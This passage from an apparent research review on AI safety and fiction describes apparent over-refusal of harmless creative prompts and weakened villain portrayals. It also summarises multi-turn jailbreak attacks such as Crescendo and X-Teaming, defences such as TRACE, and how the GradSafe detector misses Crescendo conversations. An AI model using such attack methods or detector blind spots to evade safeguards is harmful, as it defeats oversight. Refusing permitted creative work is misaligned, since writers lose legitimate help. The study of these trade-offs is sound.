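TRACE reduced attack success by 84% on the attacks used in its training and by 70% on the two new ones. This is good evidence that safety training on conversations can transfer to unfamiliar attacks, though not completely. TRACE also lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

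Training on multi-turn attacks does not always work this well. X-Teaming still succeeded on 58.3% of requests to X-Guard, although the same team developed both the attack and the defence. TRACE outperformed STAIR on AMA by just one request out of 120, but STAIR refused or only partly answered nearly half of the harmless prompts.

The test requests came from the same two collections as the training requests, so the results are better evidence of transfer to new attack methods than to new kinds of harm. TRACE also helped against AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-prompt attack, but with ten attempts it still succeeded on 38.3% of requests to Llama, down from 90.8%.

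TRACE's effect on legitimate fiction is uncertain. It treats fictional or hypothetical framing and gradual escalation as possible signs of manipulation, and a horror story can easily have both. It also considers a harmless interpretation of the request and can answer within limits, which could prevent unnecessary refusals. But the tests of harmless use consisted of single prompts, and the ordinary conversations in its training avoided sensitive subjects. A better test would have writers develop harmless crime and horror stories over many turns.

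### False alarms on real conversations

The choice of harmless test conversations can completely change how good a detector looks. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, demonstrated this with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how the model's parameters would need to change to make a compliant opening such as "Sure" more likely after a prompt. It then compares the direction of that change with the average direction for known unsafe prompts:

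$$S(x)=\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, L is lower when the compliant opening is more likely, and the gradient ∇L describes how L responds to small changes in selected parameters. The average gradient for the unsafe prompts is g. A higher score means the prompt resembles them more closely.

Sheta and colleagues applied this score to groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. They summarized the results with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

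On Llama-3.1-8B, with groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 for distinguishing the human attacks in MHJ from 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, replaced the artificial ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

The real conversations were generally longer, which gave each more chances to produce a high score. A few contained jailbreak templates or safety tests, so some of the flags may have been correct. Even so, a detector with this threshold would be unusable. The artificial conversations covered subjects such as cooking and travel, but real users also send role play and emotionally intense material, and so do many writers.

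On Llama, the detector's AUC was lower when it read all the user's messages at once (0.74) than when it read single messages (0.81). The researchers suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal from the harmful part. That explanation doesn't hold for every model, because reading everything together worked best on Qwen2.5-7B, although no setting exceeded 0.59 on that model.

GradSafe also failed on 149 successful Crescendo conversations. Its AUC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, where the attacks tended to look safer than ordinary chats. GradSafe checks only the user's messages, but much of the harmful material in a Crescendo conversation comes from the model. This is a good reason for a defence to check the model's replies too.

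### How well models play villains

A refusal obviously hinders a writer, but a model may also agree to write a villain and then do it badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 characters, mostly from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The model receives a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

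Language models then looked for places where the performance contradicted the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S=5-0.5D-0.1M+0.15T$$

D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term offsets the greater chance of a mistake in a longer performance.

| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
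| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

The biggest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty starts well before characters are outright villains. Each additional point of inconsistency severity lowers a score by at least 0.5, so the 0.59 difference between paragons and villains corresponds to roughly one more point per character.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two calculating enemies and turned their meeting into a shouting match. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score (2.96), wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Replacing manipulation with open aggression makes a thriller less interesting.

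Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the decline itself. They did not compare the same model before and after safety training. Claude models played villains worse than their general ability would suggest, but Qwen3 Max had the lowest villain score, at 2.33. In the earlier study, 94% of the folktale prompts had jailbroken Qwen3 Max, one of the highest rates, so a model can be both easy to jailbreak and poor at playing villains.

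The results for individual traits are mixed too. Deceitful and hypocritical villains received higher penalties than cruel or manipulative ones, which fits the idea that training for honesty makes villains harder to portray. But loyal villains received higher penalties than any of these, and loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. Villains were also only 2.6% of the portrayals in the larger dataset behind the benchmark. If they are similarly rare in models' training data, a shortage of examples could partly explain the weak portrayals. The models used as raters may also have had trouble judging subtle villains, which human readers could check.

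### Refusals of harmless creative work

Research on over-refusal mostly uses short questions, and there is little data on creative writing. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports a few recent cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless creative prompts, which its safety filter had classified as "violative cyber content". OpenAI's image model also refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

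These cases show that harmless creative work can trigger current safeguards, but four prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens. The cases also suggest a system can have a low overall refusal rate and still repeatedly block a particular project. Rewording may not help a writer if the filter has misclassified the subject of the work.

A useful test would pair each harmful fictional request with a harmless one that has the same characters, theme and length. For example, one request might ask for a story containing the full secret pie recipe, while the other asks only for a story in which the baker looks skilled. Researchers could then measure how often a defence blocks each version. They could also ask readers whether the harmless stories that get through are still well written, because an edit or training method that restores refusal can make harmless answers worse, as some internal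 edits to role-playing models did.

### What OpenAI's written rules cover

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* combines an overview of goals and trade-offs with direct instructions to the model.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier 2025 version of the Model Spec prohibits sexual content involving minors, even when the user supplies the text and asks the model only to transform it. It also restricts hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but lets the model transform such material when the user has supplied it.

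On a plain reading, putting hazardous information in a story would not remove the restriction. The exception for transformations is reasonable because a user who asks for a translation already has the information. It is harder to apply to prompts such as the folktales, which contain part of a harmful procedure and ask for an analysis. If the model fills in missing steps, it gives the user information they didn't supply.

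### The case for judging usable content

Refusing requests by theme would block murder mysteries, war novels and stories about abuse, but miss dangerous instructions in a cheerful scene. If a model instead withheld only details that readers could use to cause harm outside the story, it could still write a frightening poisoner, describe the victim's fear and show the consequences, while leaving out the dose and the method of preparation.

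This approach also reduces the need to judge the user's motives. A novelist and an attacker may send the same prompt, and a reply without usable instructions is acceptable for both. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards helpful answers within safety limits, follows a similar principle. In fiction, the model could often keep the scene and leave out a detail that the plot doesn't need.

Sometimes the detail does matter to the writer. A technical thriller may depend on a plausible mistake in a laboratory or a clever way around a lock. The model could invent a device or leave out part of the procedure, but some readers would notice and some authors would object. The model should decide how much detail to give based on the possible harm. A vague account of a deadly weapon harms the novel far less than an accurate one could harm the public, but there is little reason to censor a scene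 in which a burglar breaks a window.

Manipulation is harder to handle because a character's words can be usable as they stand. A convincing speech by a fraudster may reveal character and work as a script for a real fraud. Removing everything persuasive would produce the flat villains that Yi and colleagues describe. A model could tie the speech closely to the story's people and events, which would make it less useful outside the story, but a skilled reader could still adapt it.

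The rule also has to apply to the whole conversation, since a long story can supply a procedure a little at a time.

Developers need separate rules for fiction that does harm without containing instructions, such as a cruel story about a real person. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors is one such rule.
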